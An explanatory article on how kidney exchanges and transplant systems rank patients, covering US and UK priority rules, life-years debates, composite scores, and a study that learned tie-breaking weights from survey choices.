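Ruth and Tom together have 1,096 points, so Nora gets the kidney and the exchange carries out two transplants instead of three. She would still get it at 95%, with 1,251.1 points, but not at 94%, with 1,051.1. Waiting longer would not help her at 94%, because she would gain 0.07 points a day while Ruth and Tom together gained 0.14.

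### Where the numbers came from

The exchange's original points table, written in 2006, gave 125 points to any patient whose antibodies ruled out at least 80% of donors, and it ignored blood type. Woodbury and Stewart argued for replacing it in *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points*, when OPTN invited public comment in 2015. A patient at 80% can accept ten times as many donors as a patient at 98%, yet both earned the same bonus. Patients at 80% or above were also becoming more common in the pool, because hospitals often kept their easy-to-match pairs for swaps between their own patients. By June 2015, they made up 56% of the exchange's patients.

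A subcommittee with advisers from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University had worked on the new table since 2013. UNOS researchers tested 24 sets of points by repeating 136 past match runs. With the new antibody scale alone, matches rose from 22 to 35 for patients at 100% and from 31 to 39 for patients at 99%. Matches for patients with no antibodies fell from 229 to 211. Matches for patients at 80–89% fell proportionally more, from 117 to 98, although the old table had specifically favored these patients. Total matches fell from 856 to 844.

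That loss of 1.4% is far below the theoretical worst case. An AB patient with an O donor has 100 points without antibodies and 2,100 at 100%. This is a bonus of $\gamma = 20$, with which an exchange could lose as many as 20/21 of its transplants. The researchers also tried a scale that gave patients at 100% more than 10,000 points and another that gave them 1,000. The matches hardly changed, because these patients have so few possible matches. Even with the new scale, they were matched in only 0.4% of their appearances in match runs, up from 0.2%.

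Woodbury and Stewart measured inequality as the standard deviation of match rates across 86 types of pair. It was 7.41 with no points, 7.02 under the old table and 6.89 under a version close to the new one. They expected the new table to reduce inequality further over time, because matching difficult pairs early keeps them from accumulating in the pool. Rerunning old match runs can't test this, since each run starts from the pool that the old rules left. The reruns also counted planned matches, many of which never lead to a transplant.

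The points for the patient's own donor are based on a study for the subcommittee, which found that ranking whole pairs by how hard they are to match works better than ranking patients by antibodies alone. For the same reason, a patient who brings several donors gets the points for whichever donor earns the fewest. The old table gave 200 points for a perfect tissue match. Reruns without those points produced only three fewer such matches, so the subcommittee cut the bonus to 10 and kept it as a tie-breaker. It also considered guaranteeing every possible match within a single hospital, to encourage hospitals to register their easy pairs. The guarantee roughly doubled such matches but reduced the total by 4.3%, so the subcommittee gave them 75 points instead.

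A patient receives a million points if their donor has given a kidney to a stranger but the patient then doesn't receive the kidney meant for them. This had not happened to anyone in the exchange by June 2015, but the working group wanted a remedy in place. Other patients have at most a little over 3,000 points, so a plan that left out the million-point patient would need roughly 300 of the highest-scoring others to be chosen instead. In practice, the million points give the patient strict priority.

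The subcommittee also discussed a more ambitious algorithm that would hold back some matches in case better ones appeared, account for each match's chance of failing, and learn its points from data to meet goals set by the committee. The subcommittee put this off, partly because it did not yet know how to write a policy explaining to patients how such a system ranked them. The board approved the simpler table in December 2015, but it did not take effect until 24 October 2019, according to OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019).

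### The British list of objectives

The United Kingdom's exchange runs its algorithm four times a year and ranks its goals instead of adding them up. NHSBT's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026), the policy in force since April, gives five objectives in order, and each one only chooses among the plans that are still tied on the objectives above it:

1. Include as many two-way exchanges as possible, counting a three-way exchange if it contains a two-way exchange that could go ahead by itself.
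2. Carry out as many transplants as possible.
3. Use as few three-way exchanges as possible.
4. Among the three-way exchanges, have as many as possible with a two-way exchange inside them.
5. Get the highest total score for the individual transplants.

The top objective protects against late failures by favouring three-way exchanges that have a fallback. The cycle of three in Nora's pool has two fallbacks, because Sam's pair could swap with either Ruth's or Tom's. It therefore counts as a two-way exchange and ties with the swap that includes Nora. The second objective then favours the cycle because it gives three transplants, and no score could change that result for Nora. But if antibodies ruled out both fallback swaps, the cycle would not count under the first objective and Nora would get the kidney. The British rule would then give up a planned transplant, as the American table did, but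 to reduce the risk of failure rather than because Nora is hard to match.

Judgements about individual patients enter only in the fifth objective. A patient gets 50 points for each earlier matching run, up to 50 for antibodies, up to 15 for a good tissue match, and 3 if the two donors' ages are less than 20 years apart. One extra run therefore earns a patient as many points as having antibodies that exclude every donor. In the American table, the 2,000 points for a patient at 100% equal about 78 years of waiting. The difference is smaller in practice because patients with many antibodies usually miss more runs and collect British points that way. Still, the British score gives the most weight to a long wait, whatever caused it, while the American points are mostly for the antibodies that make the wait long.

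The British policy also sets when an altruistic donor's kidney should go straight to the waiting list instead of starting a chain. Before the January and July runs, the highest-priority patients on the list are offered it first. Before the April and October runs, the donor normally joins the exchange without that first offer. The kidney advisory group will review this split in February 2027. NHSBT also does not offer an altruistic donor's kidney to anyone 30 or more years older than the donor.

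The two countries also differ over patients whose donors gave a kidney but who received none in return. A British patient in this position can choose priority for kidneys from both living and deceased donors. OPTN's working group discussed priority on the deceased-donor list but left it out because including it would have required changing a separate set of rules.

NHSBT's statisticians and clinical researchers develop the rules and monitor them with advisory groups, according to its *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*. Computer scientists at the University of Glasgow supplied the exchange algorithm.

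### Ranking patients by years of life gained

Neither exchange considers how many years a kidney would add to an adult's life. American officials argued over that question for a decade as they rewrote the rules for deceased donors' kidneys. David Robinson recounts the history in *Voices in the Code* (2022). OPTN's board ordered a review in 2003 and held public hearings. The old system sometimes gave a young donor's kidney to an older patient with few years to live, or an old donor's kidney to a young patient who would later need another. "Such waste was a moral and legal problem," Robinson told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

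In 2004 the board asked the kidney committee to look into ranking patients by benefit. The committee considered a measure called life years from transplant, or LYFT. *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years* (Stedman, Ahearn and colleagues, 2025) defines LYFT as the difference between a patient's expected lifespan with a transplant and without one, and dates the idea to 1999. Suppose a 35-year-old could expect to live 15 more years on dialysis and 33 with a new kidney, while a 68-year-old could expect 5 more years on dialysis and 10 with a new kidney. Their LYFT values are 18 and 5. A ranking by LYFT alone puts the younger patient first even if the older one has waited six years longer.

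In its request for comments, OPTN (2008) proposed a single score that combined life years from transplant (LYFT) with time on dialysis and the quality of the donor's kidney. In *Moving kidney allocation forward*, Freeman, Matas and colleagues gave the American Society of Transplant Surgeons' view that the plan had some advantages but that there was no clear agreement about the role LYFT should have.

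The committee then tried weaker versions. Age matching would have favoured patients close in age to the donor. Longevity matching would direct the kidneys likely to last longest to the patients likely to live longest. Simulations put numbers on the choice, which UNOS (2012) presented in a webinar that November:

| Option | Gain in life-years | Share of kidneys to patients over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
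| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching | 8,380 | 52% |

The option that saved the most years of life gave patients over 50 one kidney in ten. The committee finally chose the option in the last row, which gives up about two thirds of the gain from LYFT and leaves the over-50s with roughly half the kidneys. It had earlier considered a mixed plan that used longevity matching for the best kidneys and, for the rest, gave priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. MDedge's editorial *Implications of the New Kidney Allocation Proposal* called that plan much better than LYFT but objected that it still moved transplants from older patients to younger ones. The committee dropped age matching in 2011, according to slides UNOS (2013) prepared for the board.

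Longevity matching drew the same complaint. *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act* (Eidelson, 2013) reports that critics said it would deliberately give good kidneys to younger patients at the expense of older ones whose medical need was as great or greater. Supporters could answer that the plan ranks people by how long they are likely to live, and that age is only evidence of this. A healthy 60-year-old could in principle rank above a 50-year-old with diabetes. But age is such strong evidence that the results are much the same as if the plan favored the young, and an older patient who misses out on a kidney gains little from knowing that the rule was about survival. Better survival estimates cannot settle whether benefit or need should come first.

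### The compromise of 2014

The board approved the new system in June 2013, and it took effect in December 2014. Under its central rule, the 20% of adult patients with the longest estimated survival get priority for the 20% of kidneys with the best donor scores (OPTN, 2013). The survival estimate uses age, diabetes, time on dialysis and earlier transplants. The system does not use this estimate to rank adults for the other 80% of kidneys.

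The same package helped patients who do badly under any ranking by expected benefit. It introduced the credit for dialysis before joining the list, which matters most to people whose doctors referred them late. Patients whose antibodies rule out at least 20% of donors get extra points, on a scale that rises with that percentage. Some patients with type B blood can accept kidneys from donors with a weaker subtype of A, which eases a problem named in the OPTN proposal, that access to a transplant depended on a patient's blood type.

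It is hard to measure how much longer patients live under a given set of rules, because patients can turn kidneys down and healthier patients may get different offers. MIT's *How should we prioritize patients waiting for kidney transplants?* describes a study that accounted for this. Under the allocation it examined, a transplant added 9.29 years to a recipient's life, compared with 7.54 if the kidneys had gone to patients at random. The system produced this gain of 1.75 years per recipient even though it was not designed to maximize life-years.

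A weakness of the 20% line is that it gives a patient just inside it priority for the best kidneys over a patient just outside it, even if their expected survival differs by weeks. The kidney committee later considered extending longevity matching to all kidneys but decided against it. According to the July minutes of OPTN (2025), the committee doubted that the survival and donor scores were good enough across the whole range and worried about access for patients in the middle.

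### One score instead of many classes

Sharp lines of this kind run through the whole system. The 2014 rules sort patients into classes and go through one class before starting on the next, so a patient just outside a distance limit can come after everyone inside it. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (2022) proposed to replace the classes with a composite allocation score, in which every relevant fact about a patient counts at once. For each goal $k$, the patient gets a rating $r_k$ between 0 and 1, and the score is

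$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, r_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 100.$$

Lungs were the first organ to move to such a score, in March 2023. The starting weights were 25 for the risk of dying on the waiting list, 25 for survival after the transplant and 20 for being under 18. Blood type, antibodies, height and having been a living donor each had a weight of 5, and short distance and ease of travel together had 10. Height counts because short patients need small lungs, which are scarce.

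To help choose weights like these, OPTN asked people to compare goals two at a time, using a method called the analytic hierarchy process. The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed it in the 1970s for decisions with several aims. For each pair, the respondent says which goal matters more and how strongly, usually on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. If goal $i$ is $a_{ij}$ times as important as goal $j$, then $a_{ji} = 1/a_{ij}$. With $n$ goals, a common way to get the weights is to take the geometric mean of each goal's answers and scale the results to add up to 100%:

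$$w_i = 100 \times \frac{\left(\prod_{j} a_{ij}\right)^{1/n}}{\sum_k \left(\prod_{j} a_{kj}\right)^{1/n}}$$

Suppose a respondent says that preventing deaths on the waiting list is twice as important as survival after transplant and six times as important as efficient placement. The respondent also says that survival after transplant is five times as important as efficient placement.

| | Waiting list | After transplant | Placement | Geometric mean | Weight |
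|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 58% |
| After transplant | 1/2 | 1 | 5 | 1.36 | 34% |
| Placement | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.32 | 8% |

These answers are slightly inconsistent. If the first goal is twice as important as the second, and the second is five times as important as the third, then the first should be ten times as important as the third, but the respondent said six. The calculation spreads the discrepancy over all three weights. Analysts can also measure its size and set aside badly inconsistent answers.

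OPTN opened these exercises to anyone who wanted to take part, including transplant staff, patients and donors' families. People who volunteer for a long questionnaire on organ policy are unlikely to be typical of the public, or even of patients. The results were only advisory, and the lung committee set the final percentages itself, using simulations of what different weights would do. Every weight is a multiple of five, which suggests negotiation, because averaging many people's answers would be unlikely to produce such round numbers.

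The committee had good reason not to adopt the answers directly. A goal's effect on the ranking depends both on its importance and on how much patients differ on it. Suppose two lung patients have ratings of 0.34 and 0.30 for the risk of dying on the list. With a weight of 25, the sicker patient gains one point. If the other patient is much closer to the donor, with a proximity rating of 1 against 0.2, a weight of 5 gives that patient four points. The closer patient therefore ranks higher, although the risk of death has five times the weight. The questionnaire included no warning about this, so a respondent who said that survival was five times as important as proximity might be dismayed by the result.

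For kidneys, the committee therefore worked more from the outcomes it wanted. It set a goal for each attribute, such as the access a group of patients should have, and researchers at MIT searched for weights that balanced the goals. According to the January update from OPTN (2025), their analysis also let members see how changing one priority would affect results before they sent a few candidate policies for full simulation. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, say the tools for this work had advanced little since computer simulation was introduced in 1995. With the old tools, a committee could test a set of weights but had to guess which ones to test. Searching from goals is a better way to find out what a set of weights means in practice, but someone still has to decide which goals to compromise when they conflict.

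### Changes to the lung score and the pause for kidneys

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review by Krynychka and Hartwig (2026), reports that early national and multicentre studies found higher lung transplant rates under the composite score, although some inequalities remained. The weights have changed since the launch, however. OPTN revised the treatment of blood type within about six months. In early 2026 its board approved an emergency change to the score, with public comment to follow within six months (OPTN 2026, February minutes).

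Patient groups protested that winter against a plan to move points from blood type and short stature to travel efficiency. The plan responded to concern about organs that recovery organisations offer out of ranked order, often to place them quickly. In a letter, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and others argued that this problem had largely resolved itself for lungs. They also cited the lung committee's own modelling, which they said showed more deaths on the waiting list, particularly among patients who are hardest to match. A composite score makes such a shift easy because moving a few points from one goal to another requires no new categories, but the shift can undo a priority that took years of consultation to agree.

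The Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, halted work on the kidney score over the same concern. In July 2025 it paused all new work on composite scores until the network had dealt with out-of-order offers. The agency said it wanted new allocation policy to rest on reliable data and to be fair to patients. One member of the kidney committee objected that the network could do both at once, and that the new score would ease many of the problems behind the pause. The November minutes of OPTN (2025) still listed the project as paused. After several years of work on a replacement, kidneys were still allocated under the 2014 classes, including the 20% rule.

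The pause also delayed changes that did not depend on a composite score. The committee had planned to give children higher priority for some kidneys from donors under 18, and had included this in the larger project because it expected to finish both together. The plan had wide support, but it was not one of the two smaller projects that the committee's leaders chose to take forward in November. They chose patient education and the removal of an outdated screening tool.

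## Learning priority weights from survey choices

OPTN's committee could explain why a prior organ donor deserves extra points, but that explanation doesn't justify choosing 150 points over 100 or 300. Freedman and colleagues describe committee-set weights as ad hoc. In 2016 they began a study that estimates weights from the choices people make when only one of two patients can have a kidney. The study grew out of a wider debate about how to give a computer moral priorities.

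### Rules, examples or both

Allen, Smit and Wallach, in *Artificial Morality*, divided the possible methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches, and researchers still use these labels.

In a top-down system, programmers write a moral theory into the software, which applies it to each case. A utilitarian program, for example, lists the options, estimates the expected benefit of each and picks the highest. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, point out that moral principles often recommend incompatible actions or none at all. They also note that an action's consequences are essentially limitless, so a computer can't add them all up. Kidney exchange avoids part of this problem, since software can count transplants and at least estimate the years of life they add. Choosing a theory is harder. In Nora's pool, a program that maximizes transplants chooses Ruth and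 Tom, while one that puts the hardest-to-match patient first chooses Nora. Ethicists defend many theories, and Freedman and colleagues doubt that programmers could justify insisting on one of them.

Programmers give a bottom-up system many cases with people's verdicts and let it find the pattern. Alan Turing suggested something similar in 1950, when he proposed building a program like a child's mind and then educating it. More recently, Delphi learned to predict moral judgements from 1.7 million human annotations, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). This approach doesn't require anyone to choose a theory, but the system may learn people's prejudices along with their principles. Its workings can also be so opaque that nobody can check whether it will respect a principle that clearly applies, an objection that *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral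 AIs* sets out in detail. Allen and colleagues add that moral education doesn't work reliably on humans, so it may not work reliably on machines either.

In a hybrid system, people decide which facts the software may consider, and the software learns from examples how much weight to give each one. Freedman and colleagues use this approach. The project began with Freedman's undergraduate thesis, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (2017), which called the method bottom-up. The 2020 paper calls it hybrid, which fits better because choosing the permitted characteristics is itself a moral judgment. If race is left out, the algorithm can't learn to favour patients of one race directly, although it could still do so indirectly through a characteristic that differs between races.

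### The proposal of 2017

Three of the five researchers behind the kidney study had already argued for learning moral judgements from people. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues wanted a general method, so that programmers would not have to invent new moral rules for every application. They considered two approaches, game theory and machine learning.

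Game theory represents a situation as a tree of possible actions, with a payoff for each person at the end of every branch. Conitzer and colleagues test this representation on the trust game. Player 1 receives $100 and may hand back any part of it. The experimenter triples that amount and gives it to player 2, who may return some to player 1. If player 1 hands back $50, player 2 gets $150 and might return $75, which leaves player 1 with $125. A selfish player 2 would return nothing, and a player 1 who expected that would hand back nothing. In practice, players usually give money in both roles.

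Conitzer and colleagues think kindness alone doesn't explain this. Player 1 has taken a risk that benefits both players, so keeping all the money would be a betrayal. What player 2 ought to do therefore depends on player 1's earlier choice as well as on the payoffs. The American points for patients who once donated an organ are also based on a past action.

A game tree can also leave out a distinction people care about. Suppose a runaway train will kill one person unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill another. The two branches of the tree have the same structure, but many people think diverting the train is wrong and letting it run is not. Conitzer and colleagues suggest marking one action at each decision as passive, and they expect other cases to need further additions to the tree.

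Machine learning needs less theory. Researchers describe each dilemma by its features, ask people for their verdicts and train a model to predict them. For a kidney, the features might include how urgently a patient needs it and how likely the patient's body is to reject it. It is less clear whether others should count, such as a patient's large donation to medical research. The model should be simple enough for people to understand how it reaches its predictions, because a moral decision needs a justification. When people disagree, the system could combine predictions of their individual verdicts by voting, or use only the values they all share.

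One objection to this plan is that a machine trained on human judgements can never be morally better than humans. Conitzer and colleagues reply that pooling many people's views can cancel out individual mistakes, and that a model may end up disagreeing with some of the verdicts it learned from. The reply works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but a prejudice most respondents share would survive the pooling, so designers have to keep it out through their choice of features.

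### Which characteristics people named

Freedman and colleagues let the public choose the features. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Respondents read a short description of the kidney waiting list and imagined a country writing a new allocation policy. Each then listed four characteristics that the policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to.

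Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. The team dropped characteristics that the UNOS algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility, and kept only categories that more people wanted to include than exclude, so race is not in the table.

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health, behavioural (such as diet and drug use) | 53 | 5 |
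| Health, general (such as cancer prognosis) | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

The top three categories went forward to the next survey because mentions fell sharply after the third, from 44 to 18. Respondents listed what came to mind, so the counts don't measure what they would accept. Nine suggested criminal record, but Freedman and colleagues note that perhaps 30 would have agreed with it if asked directly. The instructions also gave age as an example, which probably raised its count. The survey is therefore good evidence that many people think health and behaviour are relevant, but weak evidence that they would reject the categories mentioned less often.

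### Twenty-eight choices between eight patients

For the comparison survey, Freedman and colleagues gave each of the three characteristics two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problems. This made eight patient profiles and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people judged all 28 pairs in random order, deciding each time who should get a single kidney. Half saw the patients in each pair in reverse order on the screen, in case position affected the answers.

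The table shows how often respondents chose each profile in the comparisons that included it. The numbers in the left column are arbitrary labels.

| Profile | Age | Drinking | Other health | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | rare | healthy | 94.0% |
| 3 | 30 | rare | cancer | 76.8% |
| 2 | 30 | frequent | healthy | 63.2% |
| 5 | 70 | rare | healthy | 56.1% |
| 4 | 30 | frequent | cancer | 43.5% |
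| 7 | 70 | rare | cancer | 36.3% |
| 6 | 70 | frequent | healthy | 23.6% |
| 8 | 70 | frequent | cancer | 6.4% |

Age affected respondents' choices most. On average, they chose the four younger profiles 69% of the time, the four light drinkers 66% and the four patients without cancer 59%. Heavy drinking therefore reduced support for a patient more than skin cancer did, which agrees with the earlier survey, where more people named behaviour than general health. But five drinks a day is a lot, and skin cancer in remission may not be life-threatening, so the order could easily reverse for a milder habit or an active cancer, as Freedman and colleagues acknowledge.

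Profile 1 has the expected advantage on every characteristic, yet 6% of choices went against it. Some of these may have been slips, since the survey took seven minutes on average, at most 15 seconds per choice, and the fastest respondent finished in a minute and a half. Other respondents may have thought the older or sicker patient had the stronger claim. We can't tell from the percentages which choices were careless and which reflected a minority view.

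### From choices to scores

An exchange needs a weight for each profile. Freedman and colleagues got theirs from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for contests between two players. Each player $i$ has a score $p_i$, and the chance that $i$ beats $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined score:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Here the players are patients, and a patient wins a contest when a respondent chooses them. The paper gives an example with three patients, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and 100 choices for each pair. Respondents pick $a$ over $b$ 63 times, $a$ over $c$ 72 times and $b$ over $c$ 58 times. In total, $a$ wins 135 contests, $b$ wins 95 and $c$ wins 70. The best-fitting scores are the ones for which the model predicts these totals. If $a$ has a score of 1.00, they are about 0.57 for $b$ and 0.40 for $c$. For patient $a$, the check is

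$$100 \left( \frac{1.00}{1.00 + 0.57} + \frac{1.00}{1.00 + 0.40} \right) \approx 135.$$

The model matches the totals but not every individual contest. It predicts 64 wins for $a$ over $b$, 71 for $a$ over $c$ and 59 for $b$ over $c$, where respondents gave 63, 72 and 58. It can't fit all three results exactly because it has only two free numbers, the scores of $b$ and $c$. Under the model, the odds of $a$ beating $c$ equal the odds of $a$ beating $b$ multiplied by the odds of $b$ beating $c$. The observed odds of 63 to 37 and 58 to 42 therefore imply that $a$ should beat $c$ about 70 times in 100, but it won 72, so the fitted scores are a compromise. The model would do much worse if most people preferred $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, because no set of scores can represent a cycle.

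Only the ratios between scores affect the predictions, so Freedman and colleagues set the most popular profile's score to 1. They estimated the following scores from 8,092 comparisons.

| Profile | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 (30, rare drinking, healthy) | 1.000 |
| 3 (30, rare drinking, cancer) | 0.236 |
| 2 (30, frequent drinking, healthy) | 0.103 |
| 5 (70, rare drinking, healthy) | 0.070 |
| 4 (30, frequent drinking, cancer) | 0.036 |
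| 7 (70, rare drinking, cancer) | 0.024 |
| 6 (70, frequent drinking, healthy) | 0.011 |
| 8 (70, frequent drinking, cancer) | 0.003 |

The gaps between scores overstate how strongly respondents as a group favour one profile over another. Profile 2 has about one and a half times the score of profile 5, which means only that the predicted split is 60% for the young heavy drinker and 40% for the healthy 70-year-old. An algorithm that always favours the higher score would choose the young heavy drinker every time. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) later replaced the single set of scores with weights drawn at random from the range of people's views.

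### A column in the wrong order

Freedman and colleagues also estimated the scores from the characteristics. Each unfavourable characteristic multiplies a patient's score by a fixed factor, so three factors determine all eight scores. This method is useful because scoring each profile directly soon becomes impractical as characteristics and levels are added. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) describes a later kidney survey that used four characteristics with three levels each, which makes 81 profiles and 3,240 pairs, far too many for one person to judge.

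The published attribute-based scores seem to contradict the direct ones, almost certainly because of a printing error. They are 0.132 for the young light drinker with cancer and 0.291 for the young heavy drinker without cancer, which would mean that cancer reduced a patient's support more than heavy drinking did.

If the factors multiply, a young heavy drinker with cancer should score 0.132 × 0.291, or 0.038. The paper lists 0.089 for that profile and 0.038 for the healthy 70-year-old. The table's rows are in order of popularity (1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 8), but the attribute-based scores make sense only in order from profile 1 to profile 8. The right-hand column below matches each score to the profile it fits.

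| Profile | Direct | Attribute-based, as printed | Attribute-based, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.236 | 0.132 | 0.291 |
| 2 | 0.103 | 0.291 | 0.132 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.089 |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.089 | 0.038 |
| 7 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

After this change, every product is correct, and both methods rank the eight profiles in the same order. Swapping only the scores of profiles 4 and 5 would also make the products correct, but cancer would still count for more than drinking, which the survey answers rule out. Every respondent judged every pair, so the model must give drinking the larger effect because it shifted more choices.

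Freedman and colleagues printed the same column in the 2018 conference version of the paper. Their simulations used the direct scores, so the error does not affect the results. But if someone copied the attribute-based scores into an exchange, the algorithm would favour young heavy drinkers over young light drinkers with cancer in remission, contrary to the respondents' choices.

### What the scores did in a simulated exchange

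Freedman and colleagues used these scores to break ties in 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. Each day some pairs joined the pool and others left. They designed the simulated population to resemble that of the UNOS exchange where data were available.

With arbitrary tie-breaking, every profile had about the same 62% chance of a match. Breaking ties with the scores kept the overall match rate the same but gave profile 1 nearly twice the chance of profile 8. Profiles 1, 3 and 2 were substantially more likely to be matched than under arbitrary tie-breaking, and profiles 7, 6 and 8 were substantially less likely.

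Almost all of this change occurred among underdemanded pairs, as Freedman and colleagues had expected. The algorithm usually matches other pairs whatever their score, while many of the ties are between underdemanded pairs. How much an unpopular profile hurts a patient therefore depends on blood type. With a type A donor, a 70-year-old heavy drinker who has type B blood loses little, but one who has type O blood may lose the chance of a match.

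Freedman and colleagues take no position on whether this counts for or against using such scores. It could count in favour, because the scores hardly affect most pairs. But patients already disadvantaged by their blood type bear nearly all the consequences of the public's views on age and drinking.

They expect the pattern to hold in real exchanges as well. Its strength would depend on how often plans tie. The American point table counts every day of waiting, so two plans rarely have exactly the same total, and the scores would almost never affect which plan is chosen. The scores could have a large effect only in an exchange that first counts every transplant equally.

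### Why the size of the scores hardly mattered

A Bradley-Terry score reflects how reliably people choose one patient over another, and people can agree about a small difference. The score of profile 1 is more than four times that of profile 3, but this does not mean that respondents thought one transplant four times as important as the other. If all 289 respondents had slightly preferred one patient, fitting the model would have made the ratio between the two patients' scores as large as possible.

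Freedman and colleagues therefore tested whether the gaps between scores mattered. They kept the order of the profiles but replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993. In another 20 simulations, the algorithm matched each profile about as often as before. Other sets of weights in the same order also had little effect on the results.

Tie-breaking explains most of this. If two tied plans differ by one patient, the algorithm picks the plan whose patient has the higher score, however small the gap. The size of the gaps can matter when plans differ by two or more patients. Suppose one plan includes profiles 1 and 8 where the other has profiles 3 and 2. With the original scores, the first plan wins by 1.003 to 0.339. With the evenly spaced scores, the second wins by 1.997 to 1.993. Such cases were presumably too rare in the simulations, or too evenly balanced, to affect the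 totals.

The result would not hold for an exchange that added up the scores and chose the highest total. One patient with profile 1 would then outweigh seven patients, one from each of the other profiles, whose scores total 0.483. If Nora had profile 1, Ruth profile 3 and Tom profile 2, the exchange would choose Nora over Ruth and Tom and perform one fewer transplant. With the evenly spaced scores, Ruth and Tom would win by 1.997 to 1. Those scores are so close together that they could reduce the number of transplants only if a plan included at least 143 patients.

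### What the survey can't support

Freedman and colleagues present the study as a demonstration and advise against using their weights in a real exchange. The survey's patients were all aged 30 or 70, and a real version would need more values for each characteristic. Mechanical Turk workers may not represent the public. Respondents also had no expert advice, so they may, for example, have penalized patients with skin cancer in remission for a risk that a doctor would call small. The researchers want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to take part in any real version. They do not assume that doctors should decide everything, since medical training is little help in judging how much it matters that a patient has young children.

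The survey also described a different system from kidney exchange. Respondents read about the waiting list and chose which of two patients should get a single kidney. In an exchange, each patient brings a donor, so choosing one patient can decide whether several others get a transplant. Someone who would give a spare kidney to the younger patient might think differently if the older patient's donor were about to give a kidney to a stranger. Applying the survey answers to an exchange assumes that respondents' priorities would be the same there, which the study did not test.

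### Asking about outcomes instead

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that asking people to choose between two patients confuses means with ends. In their view, people care about what an allocation system achieves, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list, longer survival after transplant and fair access, and choices between patients reveal this only indirectly. The researchers make the same objection to the comparisons of goals behind the American composite scores. They instead ask people to compare the overall results of two hypothetical heart transplant policies, and a computer then works out which rules for ranking patients would produce the results people want.

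The method assumes that a person values an outcome by multiplying its score on each goal by a fixed weight and adding the results. Each answer rules out some weights. Suppose there are two goals, with weights $w$ and $1-w$, and policy X scores 0.8 on the first and 0.6 on the second, while policy Y scores 0.6 and 0.8. Someone who prefers X must have a $w$ above 1/2. If the next question compares X with a policy that scores 0.96 and 0.28, and the person still prefers X, their $w$ must be below 2/3. The algorithm keeps choosing questions that narrow the range, then switches to a slower procedure that is guaranteed to converge on the right weights if the answers are consistent. Participants needed about 40 questions each.

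Zilberstein and colleagues combined the participants' weights into one objective and searched for a policy to match it. They compared each policy with the best result achievable with full knowledge of which patients and organs would arrive. The current US heart allocation policy reached 66% of that result, and the new policy reached 95%. Some gap was expected because the current policy was not designed for this objective, but the new policy also did better on nearly every separate goal.

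Some participants also explained their answers in their own words. Language models given these explanations predicted people's choices no better than the fixed weights did. This is some evidence that simple weights are adequate for such questions.

People asked to compare the outcomes of whole policies can say how many deaths on the waiting list they would accept for longer survival after transplant. The resulting weights can serve as a main objective, whereas those from Freedman and colleagues' survey could only break ties. But such questions leave out moral views about how individuals should be treated. Someone may believe that a hospital should never hold a patient's past drinking against them, whatever the effect on survival rates. They could act on that belief when choosing between two patients, but not when comparing death and survival rates.

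## Which patient characteristics may count

Someone who believes that past drinking should never count objects to giving it any weight. Researchers have to settle such objections before a survey starts, because an algorithm can't learn a weight for something the survey left out. Clark, Leech and colleagues (2012), in *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?*, had to do this when planning a British survey about deceased donors' kidneys. Their pilot told 60 people whether each hypothetical patient had a job. Some objected that this discriminated against people who had retired or were too ill to work, and most thought it should be removed, so the researchers dropped it. Pilot respondents ranked whether a patient's illness was self-inflicted highly, but the researchers dropped that too, because doctors had told them that alcohol and drugs rarely cause the need for a kidney transplant.

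### Waiting time

Ranking patients by waiting time means that nobody has to judge whose life matters more, and each patient can expect their turn to come. The main objection is that people start waiting at different points in their illness. A patient with good insurance and an attentive doctor joins the list early, so a queue can reward advantages unrelated to need. Ranking by waiting time also does not account for how much each patient would gain from a kidney.

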